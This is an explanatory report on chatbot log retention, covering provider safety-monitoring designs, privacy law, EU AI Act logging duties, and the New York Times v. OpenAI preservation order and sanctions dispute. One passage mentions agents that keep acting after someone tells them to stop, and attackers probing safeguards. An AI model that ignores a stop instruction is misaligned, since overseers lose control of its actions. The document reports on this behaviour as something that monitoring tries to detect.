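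Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer store the monitored conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of recent traffic and sends any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review it. Anthropic said it had developed the design with more than 100 customers and would introduce it in phases from the autumn. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

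*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise Pushback* (Willing, 2026) called Anthropic's policy change a reversal, which is only partly right. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a default minimum retention period of 30 days for every model on its list, including the new Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The temporary offer of zero data retention covered eligible customers' internal business use of the Fable models but not Mythos, and Anthropic could withdraw it at any time. The offer could also extend to the business customers of some products built on Claude, but the June rule still applied to everyone else.

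### What each arrangement leaves after an incident

The dispute was about detecting attackers, but its outcome also determines where investigators have to look when an AI system harms someone.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | What the AI company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API retention | The AI company, for up to 30 days, and the customer if its app saved the text | The text and the results of its safety checks |
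| Zero data retention with checks on single requests | The customer, if its app saved the text | Account and usage data, and limited safety signals |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, with customer storage | The customer | Account and usage data, and the type and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The customer | Warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them |

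Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model with Private Safety Processing, and the chatbot tells a customer to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. OpenAI could show that the pharmacy's account was in use at the time and whether the monitoring had raised an alert. The pharmacy would have the text of the conversation, but it would also be an obvious target for a lawsuit, so the injured customer would depend on a possible defendant for the main evidence.

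An absence of alerts would prove little in that case, because wrong medical advice to an innocent user doesn't resemble the examples Anthropic and OpenAI give of what they look for. Anthropic says its system looks for stolen passwords and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. OpenAI gives similar examples of attackers who probe its safeguards or disguise a threat as research, but it also mentions agents that keep acting after someone tells them to stop.

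CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports an interview with Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research. He said that under its June rule, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case material with the customer. He said that Private Safety Processing detects misuse while protecting privacy, but is not a forensic record and was never presented as one by OpenAI. In his view, zero data retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer.

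Whether the customer can do that work depends on its own choices. Under Anthropic's new system, businesses store the data under their own retention policies, The Stack reports, and someone on their staff has to read the warnings. A large bank probably has a security team that already does this, but a small company with a chatbot on its website may not. Gogia also pointed out that software cannot detect a pattern over time unless it keeps some information about earlier requests. An investigator who hears that a company retained nothing should therefore ask what the monitoring software kept, and for how long.

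The June rule would have left outsiders a better record, at least for a month. But Anthropic chose 30 days in order to catch attackers whose requests arrive close together. People injured by bad advice, or the families of people who have died, often need longer to discover that an AI system was involved.

### Encrypted and on-device chatbots

Customer-held keys give businesses some of the protection that end-to-end encryption gives users of private messaging apps. In those apps, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it passes on. Chatbot conversations are harder to protect this way because the recipient is a model that has to process the text. If the model runs in a data centre, the text normally has to be decrypted there while the model writes its reply.

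A company could still encrypt the stored conversation with a key that exists only on the user's device. It would then have nothing readable to give a court, though it would probably still have non-content data such as the account name and the times of use. An investigator could establish that someone had used the chatbot for three hours on the night of a death. To read the conversation, the investigator would need the user's device and a way to unlock it, and could not recover the text if the only key had been lost.

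Safety checks would also be less useful as evidence. A company could run a classifier while the text was readable and keep only the result, as OpenAI does for businesses with Private Safety Processing. The family might then obtain proof that the software had detected a risk of suicide, but they could not judge whether the chatbot's next reply had helped or made things worse.

When a model runs on the user's own device, the developer may have no record that the conversation took place. The device is then the main source of evidence, and Murtuza's recovery of prompts from such software suggests that it can be a good one. It may also contain the exact model that wrote the replies, whereas a provider may have since updated or withdrawn its model. But a single device is easy to lose, damage or wipe, and no one at the developer could have seen a warning sign in the conversation and acted on it.

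These designs protect users from more than investigators, because a company that cannot read its users' conversations also cannot leak them, sell advertising based on them or surrender them in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the user. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that chatbot conversations may be among the most personally sensitive records people will ever have. The same applies to the great majority of conversations, which never harm anyone.

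### A worked timeline

An invented case shows the effect of these periods. A woman called Anna uses a chatbot on a personal account for the last time on day 0 and dies that night. On day 40 her sister learns from one of Anna's friends that Anna had been talking to the chatbot about suicide. On day 90 the family's lawyer writes to the company to demand that it preserve the conversation. No court has ordered the company to suspend its deletions, as one ordered OpenAI to do during the New York Times lawsuit.

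| What happened to the last chat | Day 40, when the family learns of it | Day 90, when the lawyer writes |
|---|---|---|
| Anna left it saved | The company has it | The company has it, unless someone has deleted the chat or the account |
| Anna deleted it on day 0 | Erased by day 30 | Erased |
| Anna used a temporary chat | Erased by day 30 | Erased |
| Software flagged it before Anna deleted it | Anthropic may have the text and the scores, and OpenAI may have kept the text for security reasons | The same |

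The company's schedule would not erase the saved chat, but the family could still cause its deletion by closing the account. Relatives often close a dead person's accounts, and OpenAI treats deleting a ChatGPT account like deleting a chat. If Anna's brother could log in and closed the account on day 45, the company would erase the conversation by about day 75, two weeks before the lawyer's letter. Anyone who suspects that a chatbot played a part in a death should leave the account open and, if they lawfully can, export the conversations.

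If Anna deleted the chat or used a temporary one, the lawyer's delay made no difference, because the company's copy was gone by day 30, ten days before the family heard about the conversation. Even a letter on day 20 might have been too late, because the company would ordinarily keep the copy for at most 30 days and could have erased it sooner. The 30 days also start when the chat is deleted, so if Anna had deleted an important conversation three weeks before she died, the family would have had at most nine days after her death to save it.

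Other traces might survive. If Anna had used ChatGPT to write a letter and saved it as a separate file, deleting the chat would not have deleted the letter. If she had rated one of Claude's replies, Anthropic could keep data about that exchange for five years. Her phone might also hold fragments of the text. If she had let Anthropic train on her chats, a de-identified copy might exist too, but her family would be unlikely to find it among everyone else's.

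The family has the most time if the conversation was flagged. Anthropic could keep the text until about day 730 and the scores until about day 2,555, but these are maximums, and they apply only if the software judged that the conversation broke the usage policy. OpenAI's security exception has no fixed length, so the lawyer could not tell from the published rules whether a flagged chat still existed on day 90.

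If Anna's employer had set ChatGPT Enterprise to the minimum retention period of 90 days, the lawyer's letter would arrive just as her saved chats were expiring, and a single day could decide whether they still existed. If she had used a model through another company's app, the model's supplier would ordinarily have deleted its abuse logs by day 30, and the family would depend on whatever the app's owner had kept.

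The first copies to disappear are therefore those the user chose to hide. Anna's saved chats might consist of recipes and work emails, and anyone who read only those would conclude that the chatbot played no part in her death. Flags correct this only when the software detects the danger. A hidden conversation that the software wrongly classed as harmless is the most likely to be missing, and it would also best show how the company's safeguards failed.

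## What privacy law and AI law require to be deleted or kept

OpenAI and Anthropic erase a deleted chat within 30 days, but no statute sets that period. Privacy law in Europe and California requires companies to have a reason for keeping personal data and to erase much of it on request, but lets them choose the exact retention period. Some newer AI laws require companies to keep records, but as of December 2026 very little in them applies to ordinary chatbot logs.

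### What the GDPR requires

Under the storage limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may keep data in a form that identifies someone only for as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. OpenAI can justify keeping a saved chat for years because the user expects to find it in their history. Once the user deletes the chat, the company needs another reason to keep it, such as investigating abuse. The fine for breaking the rule can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR has no comparable fine for erasing a chat on schedule when nobody has asked for the chat, so a cautious company will tend to delete.

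Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of their data and to know why the company holds it, who has received it and how long the company expects to keep it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. A safety flag on a user's chat is information about that user, so the user has a good argument for obtaining it. The argument is much weaker for a system prompt that millions of users share, and the company could also object that releasing the prompt would expose a trade secret.

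Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw consent. Article 18 lets people have their data restricted, so the company keeps it but mostly stops using it. Restriction can be more valuable to someone who has been harmed, because it preserves data they may need as evidence.

### One deletion request, with and without a lawsuit

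Suppose Jonas, who lives in Berlin, has asked a chatbot about his back pain for a year and now wants the company to erase everything. He has no complaint against anyone. The company would deal with his request roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the request comes from the account holder.
2. It finds every copy it can tie to Jonas, including memory entries, uploaded files, ratings and safety flags.
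3. It decides whether Article 17 gives him a ground for erasing each item. The chats are easy, because the company kept them only for his use. A flag on a question about buying painkillers without a prescription is harder, because the company can argue that it still needs the flag to detect abuse.
4. It checks whether an exception applies. None covers the chats.
5. It erases the data and tells any outside service that received them, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.
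6. It replies to Jonas, normally within a month, though it can take two months more over a complex request. If it refuses any part, it must give its reasons and tell him that he can complain to a regulator or go to court.

A deletion request doesn't cover chats that the company has made truly anonymous, because the GDPR no longer applies to them. If the company could still work out whose chat it was, the chat remains personal data. A deletion request therefore covers the de-identified copies that Anthropic keeps for up to five years, unless the company can no longer tell whose chats they were.

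Suppose that Jonas followed the chatbot's advice, ended up in hospital and sued the company before asking it to erase his chats. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the exceptions to erasure, including data a company needs for the "establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". The company can therefore keep the chats about his back. It would struggle to justify keeping the chats about his holiday plans, because the exception covers only data necessary for the claim. For the same reason, a company can't keep everyone's chats in case one of its users sues.

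A second exception covers data that a company must keep by law. Bird & Bird's *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing*, a law firm's guide, specifies that the obligation must come from the law of the EU or a member state. A US court's order to preserve chats does not qualify, so a company under such an order would need another ground for refusing a European user's erasure request, such as the exception for legal claims.

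Jonas may also want to stop the company from deleting a conversation. If he had the crucial conversation in a temporary chat, the company would ordinarily erase it within 30 days. Article 18 lets him demand restriction when the company no longer needs the data but he needs them for a legal claim. The company must then store the chat, and without his consent it may use it only for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. This is the closest thing to a preservation order that a user in the EU can get without going to court. It works even if he has already pressed delete, as long as the server copy still exists.

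The right belongs only to the person the data are about. Someone attacked by a chatbot user can't use it to preserve the attacker's conversations, except perhaps for passages about the victim. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of the dead, so bereaved families have to rely on other laws, such as the UK's rules on preserving a dead child's data for a coroner.

### How California differs

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents similar rights against larger businesses. A business may keep personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. Residents can ask for a copy, correction or deletion of their information, and the business has 45 days to respond but can extend that by another 45. It can refuse to delete what it needs for security or to comply with the law, and the act does not prevent it from defending itself in court.

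California law differs from the GDPR in ways that matter to an investigator. Its deletion right covers information that the business collected from the person, so a safety flag that the company's own software produced may remain after a deletion request. The user may still be able to see the flag, because the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to a copy extends to inferences a business draws about someone.

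A California business can also comply with a deletion request by de-identifying the information instead of erasing it, so the text of a conversation might remain.

California has no counterpart to Article 18. Residents can limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but they cannot make the business keep information it was about to delete. A Californian in Jonas's position would have to rely on the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

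### How many people ask

California requires businesses that handle the data of 10 million or more residents to publish the number of privacy requests they receive. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (9 June 2026) gives 2024 figures for users worldwide.

| Request | Received | Completed in whole or in part | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of data | 1,633,986 | 1,633,452 | 534 | 0.03% |
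| Deletion | 751,976 | 739,248 | 12,728 | 1.7% |
| Correction | 76,626 | 75,560 | 1,066 | 1.4% |

OpenAI received more than 2,000 deletion requests a day. It has hundreds of millions of users, so it can hardly have counted every chat they deleted from their history, and far more conversations must have disappeared than the table shows. More than twice as many people asked for a copy as asked for deletion. This helps preserve evidence, because a user who has downloaded a conversation no longer depends on the company to keep it.

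OpenAI responded to each kind of request in less than 72 hours on average. This is far faster than either law requires, and it leaves little time for anyone who wants to stop a deletion.

The figures do not show how often legal disputes prevent deletion. OpenAI says it may deny a request if, for example, it cannot verify the account, but it gives no breakdown of the reasons for denial. It also counts partly completed requests as completed, so the table would list a request as completed even if OpenAI erased most of the user's data but kept one conversation for a lawsuit.

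### The EU's duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires any system the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work (appliedAI Institute, *Record Keeping*).

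These logs might not contain whole conversations. Article 12 requires logs to record events that help people trace risks and monitor the system, and it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A log could show that a recruitment tool scored a CV at 14:02 and reported an error, without including the CV or the reasons for the score.

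The six-month requirement is also less firm than it looks. Article 19 (RGPD, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*) makes an exception where other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR makes an exception to erasure where another law requires a company to keep data, so each law makes an exception for the other. The most sensible reading is that a provider may refuse to erase the required log for six months, but may not rely on the AI Act to keep more data than the log needs. No court has decided the point, because the duty to keep these logs has not yet begun.

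### When the duties begin

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, and the new dates took effect three days later.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
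|---|---|---|
| Record events and keep logs for six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Disputed |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI (Article 50) | Providers of chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
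| Document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Older systems may be exempt, because the amended Act covers a system already on the market at the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that this exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new units. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly might never have to keep a log.

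Sources disagree on when Article 73 starts to apply because the postponement covers only part of the Act, and Article 73 is in a different part. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date and does not list Article 73 among the exceptions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* therefore mark the article as in force since that day. But the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give later dates, December 2027 and August 2028.

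The bank's reading is probably right. The rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so until December 2027 it is hard to say who would have to report. The exemption for older systems also supports this reading, because it covers the whole Act.

### What happens after a serious incident

Serious incidents under the Act include deaths and serious harm to someone's health. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread breach of the law or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete report first if it follows up with a complete one.

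The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule protects the model and its settings, which the provider might otherwise change while looking for the fault. It protects conversations less, because a provider that lets a log expire on schedule has not altered the system by investigating it. Article 73 does not separately require the provider to attach the log to the report or to keep it longer than Article 19 requires.

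The European Commission's guidance on these reports was due in August 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) followed that September, and Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft. It covers when a provider "becomes aware" of an incident, which matters for chatbots because a company has no deadline to report a user's death if nobody tells it about the death.

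### Whether an ordinary chatbot is covered

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The classification depends on a system's intended use, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) explains. The listed uses include education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. General conversation is not listed, even if a user regularly talks about suicide.

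The position changes if someone builds a chatbot for a listed use. Punzi and colleagues conclude that if a bank ranks job applicants with a tool built on OpenAI's model, the company that built the tool has the high-risk duties, not OpenAI. That company has to keep only the logs it controls, so it would need a contract that settles which records OpenAI keeps and for how long. The amended Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the builder needs from its supplier.

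Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires OpenAI and Anthropic, as makers of powerful general-purpose models, to document and report serious incidents involving the models that pose the greatest risks. Both companies have also signed a voluntary code of practice with more detailed terms. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code calls for companies to send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the documentation for at least five years. The duty covers the company's documentation of the incident, which might well include the relevant messages, but the company decides which parts of a conversation belong in it.

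The July amendments also gave the European Commission's AI Office a potentially more important power to order the makers of chatbots it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. The office now supervises chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model, including ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit a person's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. If the office suspected that a chatbot had manipulated a vulnerable teenager, it could therefore order the company to keep the conversations.

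An injured user or a family can complain to the office but cannot make it act. If a national regulator asks the office to step in, it has up to four months to say whether it will, and a deleted chat would ordinarily be gone after one month. The office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a family could not count on the office for evidence in a lawsuit. The office has five years to fine a company for a breach, but the evidence may be gone long before then.

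### US state laws

The main state laws of 2025 require companies to report on safety but not to keep conversations. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. The report may not include any personal information about users. Officials will therefore learn from the report how many referrals a company made, but not whether the chatbot made them at the right moment or what it wrote next.

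California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours. Both laws mainly address large-scale dangers, so one user's suicide after months of conversation would not normally count. SB 53, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

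State legislators have since proposed much more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and sorts their provisions under headings such as age checks, testing, and harm detection and response. The three data protection headings are restrictions on training, restrictions on advertising, and limits on collection and sharing. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, has provisions on training and on collection and sharing. No heading in the tracker covers keeping conversations or handing them over.

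The tracker doesn't prove that no state has such a duty, since a bill could contain one under another heading. But it suggests that state legislators who worry about chatbots mostly want companies to hold less data about users. An investigator in the United States will therefore probably depend on the company's retention policy, or on a preservation demand that arrives before the logs are deleted.

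### The case for deleting by default

A law requiring companies to keep every conversation for six months would mostly preserve the conversations of people whom no chatbot ever harmed. Hackers, divorce lawyers and police investigating something else could then obtain them. The teenager whose ChatGPT logs became public during his lawsuit against social media companies had no dispute with OpenAI. People who know that a company must keep their conversations may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who have nobody else to talk to.

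In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a milder version of such a law, a 2006 directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The directive did not cover what people said. The court rejected it partly because it applied to everyone, including people with no connection to any crime. A minimum retention period for chatbots would also apply to everyone, and it would cover the content of their conversations.

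### The case for a minimum retention period

Supporters of a minimum retention period can point out that current rules let a possible defendant decide how long to keep the evidence against it. In the hypothetical case of Anna, whose family wrote to the company 90 days after her death, a six-month minimum would have preserved the chats that the company deleted on a 30-day schedule.

The EU has already accepted a six-month retention period for logs from software that screens job applications. Rejection does real harm to an applicant, but a death is worse, and it is odd that the law should protect evidence of the first and not the second. Deletion can also affect people other than the user. If a man plans an attack with a chatbot's help and then deletes the chat, his victims have an interest in that record but no say in its deletion.

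A minimum retention period could also be less intrusive than ordinary storage if the law treated deleted chats as Article 18 treats restricted data. The company would have to keep a deleted chat for six months, could not use it for training or advertising, and could open it only for a court, a coroner or the user. The Court of Justice has been more willing to accept limited measures, such as orders that quickly freeze particular people's data.

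The disagreement is over whether restrictions on access to retained logs would work. Article 18 of the GDPR lets a company use restricted data for legal claims, and any exception for courts would also give access to litigants whose cases have nothing to do with AI. A minimum retention period is easier to defend if the same law limits who can open the logs and for what kind of case.

Preserving only the conversations connected with a reported harm would expose far fewer people, but it would not save anything the company had deleted before the report. A minimum retention period is meant to prevent that loss. Retention also does not guarantee access, because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, no standard procedure exists for obtaining evidence from a provider. Unless the law also created one, a family could know that the conversation existed and still have to sue to read it.

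## How a lawsuit stops deletion

In the United States, a company may delete conversations on its own schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit in which they would be relevant. It must then keep the relevant ones, even if it promised in its privacy policy to erase them. In 2025, in a lawsuit over newspaper articles, a federal court in New York extended this duty to most of the conversations that ChatGPT users around the world deleted.

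### When the duty to preserve begins

The publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) rely on *Fujitsu v. Federal Express*, a 2001 appeals court decision. It requires a party to preserve evidence once the party has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should have known that it might be relevant to a future one, so the duty can begin before anyone sues. A letter from a family's lawyer clearly gives notice, and a news report that blames a chatbot for a death may too.

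The company then has to impose a litigation hold, suspending its routine deletion of anything relevant. Many firms do this largely by telling staff not to throw things away, but at a chatbot company software does most of the deleting, so engineers have to exempt the relevant accounts from automatic deletion.

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), which both sides in the OpenAI case cite, a federal judge in New York wrote that a company under a hold need not keep every email or electronic document. Courts ask whether the effort to preserve records is proportionate to the needs of the case. The company makes the first decision about what is relevant, usually before the other side knows what records exist.

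### Penalties for losing evidence

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal court may do about the spoliation of electronic records. State courts, where families can also sue, have their own rules. A federal court first asks three questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because a lawsuit had begun or was likely?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
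3. Is it impossible to restore the information or get it from somewhere else?

The rule provides a penalty only if all three answers are yes, and the penalty then depends on what else the court finds.

| What the court finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The loss damaged the other side's case | Order measures to repair the damage, but nothing greater than that requires |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the information | Presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party |

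The heavier penalties require proof of intent, and even serious carelessness is not enough. The federal appeals court for New York held in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that the other side has to show only that intent was more likely than not. Judges can infer intent from the circumstances, but a company that erased a chat under a schedule it published years earlier can point to that schedule as an innocent explanation.

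In the invented case, Anna used a temporary chat on the night she died. Suppose her family's lawyer wrote to the company on day 20, and its software still erased the chat on day 30. The company had notice and did nothing to stop the deletion. If her phone holds no copy, the text cannot be replaced, and a court could let the family tell the jury about the deletion or bar the company from offering its own evidence that the chat was harmless. To get the presumption that the chat was damaging, the family would have to show that the company allowed the deletion to keep the chat out of the case. They would probably fail if an engineer had simply forgotten to exempt the account.

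If the lawyer wrote on day 90, as in the original example, the family would probably get no remedy under Rule 37(e), because the company erased the chat before it had any duty to keep it.

A different part of the rule, Rule 37(b), applies when a party disobeys a court order. The court can treat disputed facts as proved or bar the party from contesting them, without finding that the party meant to deprive anyone of evidence. A preservation order therefore makes a later loss of evidence less likely and easier to punish.

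### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of Times articles to train models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them for users. The second claim made users' conversations relevant, because they would show how often ChatGPT did so.

In January 2024 the Times wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve records of users' requests and the models' output. OpenAI replied on 29 February that keeping everything indefinitely would be disproportionate and infeasible, and that it would continue to follow its privacy policies. OpenAI says the Times then raised no objection for ten months. The publishers' later motion cites, but does not quote, an email the Times sent five days after OpenAI's reply.

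In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its "output logs", the term both sides use for ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, denied the request but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had deleted instead of destroying them.

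When the publishers renewed their request in May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do this. On 13 May Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. It did not cover data OpenAI had already deleted.

Three days later Wang (2025) refused to reconsider, and repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users delete more of their chats than others do, a sample of the surviving chats will understate the copying.

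OpenAI objected that nobody had produced evidence of any such user. In a 23 May brief, OpenAI (2025) added that by the publishers' own estimate only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. But OpenAI also said in the brief that the publishers wanted to search more than 60 billion records, and 0.006% of 60 billion is 3.6 million.

The company had a stronger argument about the API, through which other businesses use its models. In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that API customers cannot ask it to delete particular logs, and that its standard policy is to delete all API logs after 30 days. Someone trying to hide copying therefore could not have chosen which logs to delete. Wang had nevertheless kept API logs within the order.

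On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025) adds that Stein thought the challenge might be premature because the two sides were still negotiating. A district judge can overturn such an order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein could have upheld it even if he would not have issued it himself.

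The people most affected by the order were not parties to the case. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. One user, a company called Spark Innovations, tried to join the case to object, but the court refused on procedural grounds. The Times's own conversations had better protection because, according to OpenAI, the newspaper's 2023 customer contract prevented OpenAI from saving some of them.

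The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the order, which the court approved on 9 October. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, with these limits:

- OpenAI must continue to hold the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
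- It must keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the users are.
- Its ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) remain.

OpenAI says the data it still holds dates from April to September 2025. The period probably starts before the order because chats deleted in late April were still on the servers on 13 May. Only a small legal and security team can open the data, and only to meet legal obligations.

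### Keeping a conversation without being able to search it

According to the publishers, OpenAI first puts its logs in searchable "30-day tables", then either deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. OpenAI similarly says it can search the last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations but stores the full archive elsewhere in a form it cannot search.

Compression saves space by replacing repeated strings of characters with shorter codes. Software can restore the text exactly, but until then a sentence from a news article may not appear in the file in recognisable form. To find that sentence, OpenAI would have to decompress the files before searching them. It gave the court estimates of what this would cost for the whole archive, but they are redacted in the public version of its brief.

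The publishers allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of chats on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, and they treat compression and deletion as part of the same misconduct. The two differ under Rule 37(e) because a compressed chat isn't lost if OpenAI can restore it. The dispute is then about who pays to unpack it. OpenAI has told the court that it cannot retrieve the chats it deleted for users.

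The publishers had proposed that OpenAI search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing them. This would have preserved the relevant chats and let OpenAI erase the rest, intruding on far fewer people than the order did. OpenAI rejected the proposal, saying it had no tool that could do such a search. The publishers now say that claim was false.

### The sanctions motion of July 2026

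The publishers were already seeking penalties over the missing logs in January 2026 (Lidgett, 2026, *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*). They filed a much broader motion on 9 July, after questioning Vinnie Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given the court five sworn statements about the company's data systems.

OpenAI had first put Monaco forward in January to testify on its behalf about its efforts to stop ChatGPT from reproducing training text. Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*, found that Monaco had prepared for only two to five hours and had spoken only to lawyers. Wang also found that more than 200 objections by OpenAI's lawyer had obstructed the questioning. The publishers questioned Monaco again on 8 April, and Wang put off any decision on penalties.

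The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most of the second session is redacted in the public court papers. Outsiders therefore know its contents mainly through the publishers' description. The table compares the publishers' main allegations with OpenAI's position. Most of OpenAI's answers come from its 2025 filings, which predate the motion.

| The publishers' allegation | OpenAI's answer |
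|---|---|
| After the Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API logs. | Users chose to delete the chats. OpenAI followed its published policies, which it had explained to the Times in February 2024, and deleted nothing in response to the lawsuit. |
| OpenAI kept deleting chats after the order of 13 May 2025, including more than a million of those chosen for a sample of 20 million. | In June 2025 it told the court that it was preserving the text of consumer and API conversations from then on. |
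| OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for articles, though it had already built search tools and had a de-identified set of 78 million chats by June 2023. | It could run simple text searches on the last 30 days of chats, but not search the whole archive for all the publishers' articles. The project that used the 78 million chats addressed a different question. |
| OpenAI intended to deprive the publishers of evidence. | It told them openly what it was doing, which is the opposite of hiding evidence. |

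OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company accused the publishers of trying to avoid having to prove their case and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the publishers misdescribed events and objected to routine practices.

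OpenAI took some steps to comply with the May order, although the publishers say it took none. The October agreement, which the publishers signed, refers to data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order, and Wang acknowledged in May 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to comply. But OpenAI's own brief that month said it had set aside only "certain" ChatGPT data and would need months of engineering to preserve everything. It is quite possible that some chats disappeared while the order was in force.

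The million chats missing from the sample are the most specific evidence of this, but whether the order covered them depends on when they were deleted. The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI did not hand over the sample until December. The order would not have covered a chat that a user deleted in October, though the ordinary duty to preserve evidence might have. The publishers say the deletions happened while the order was in force.

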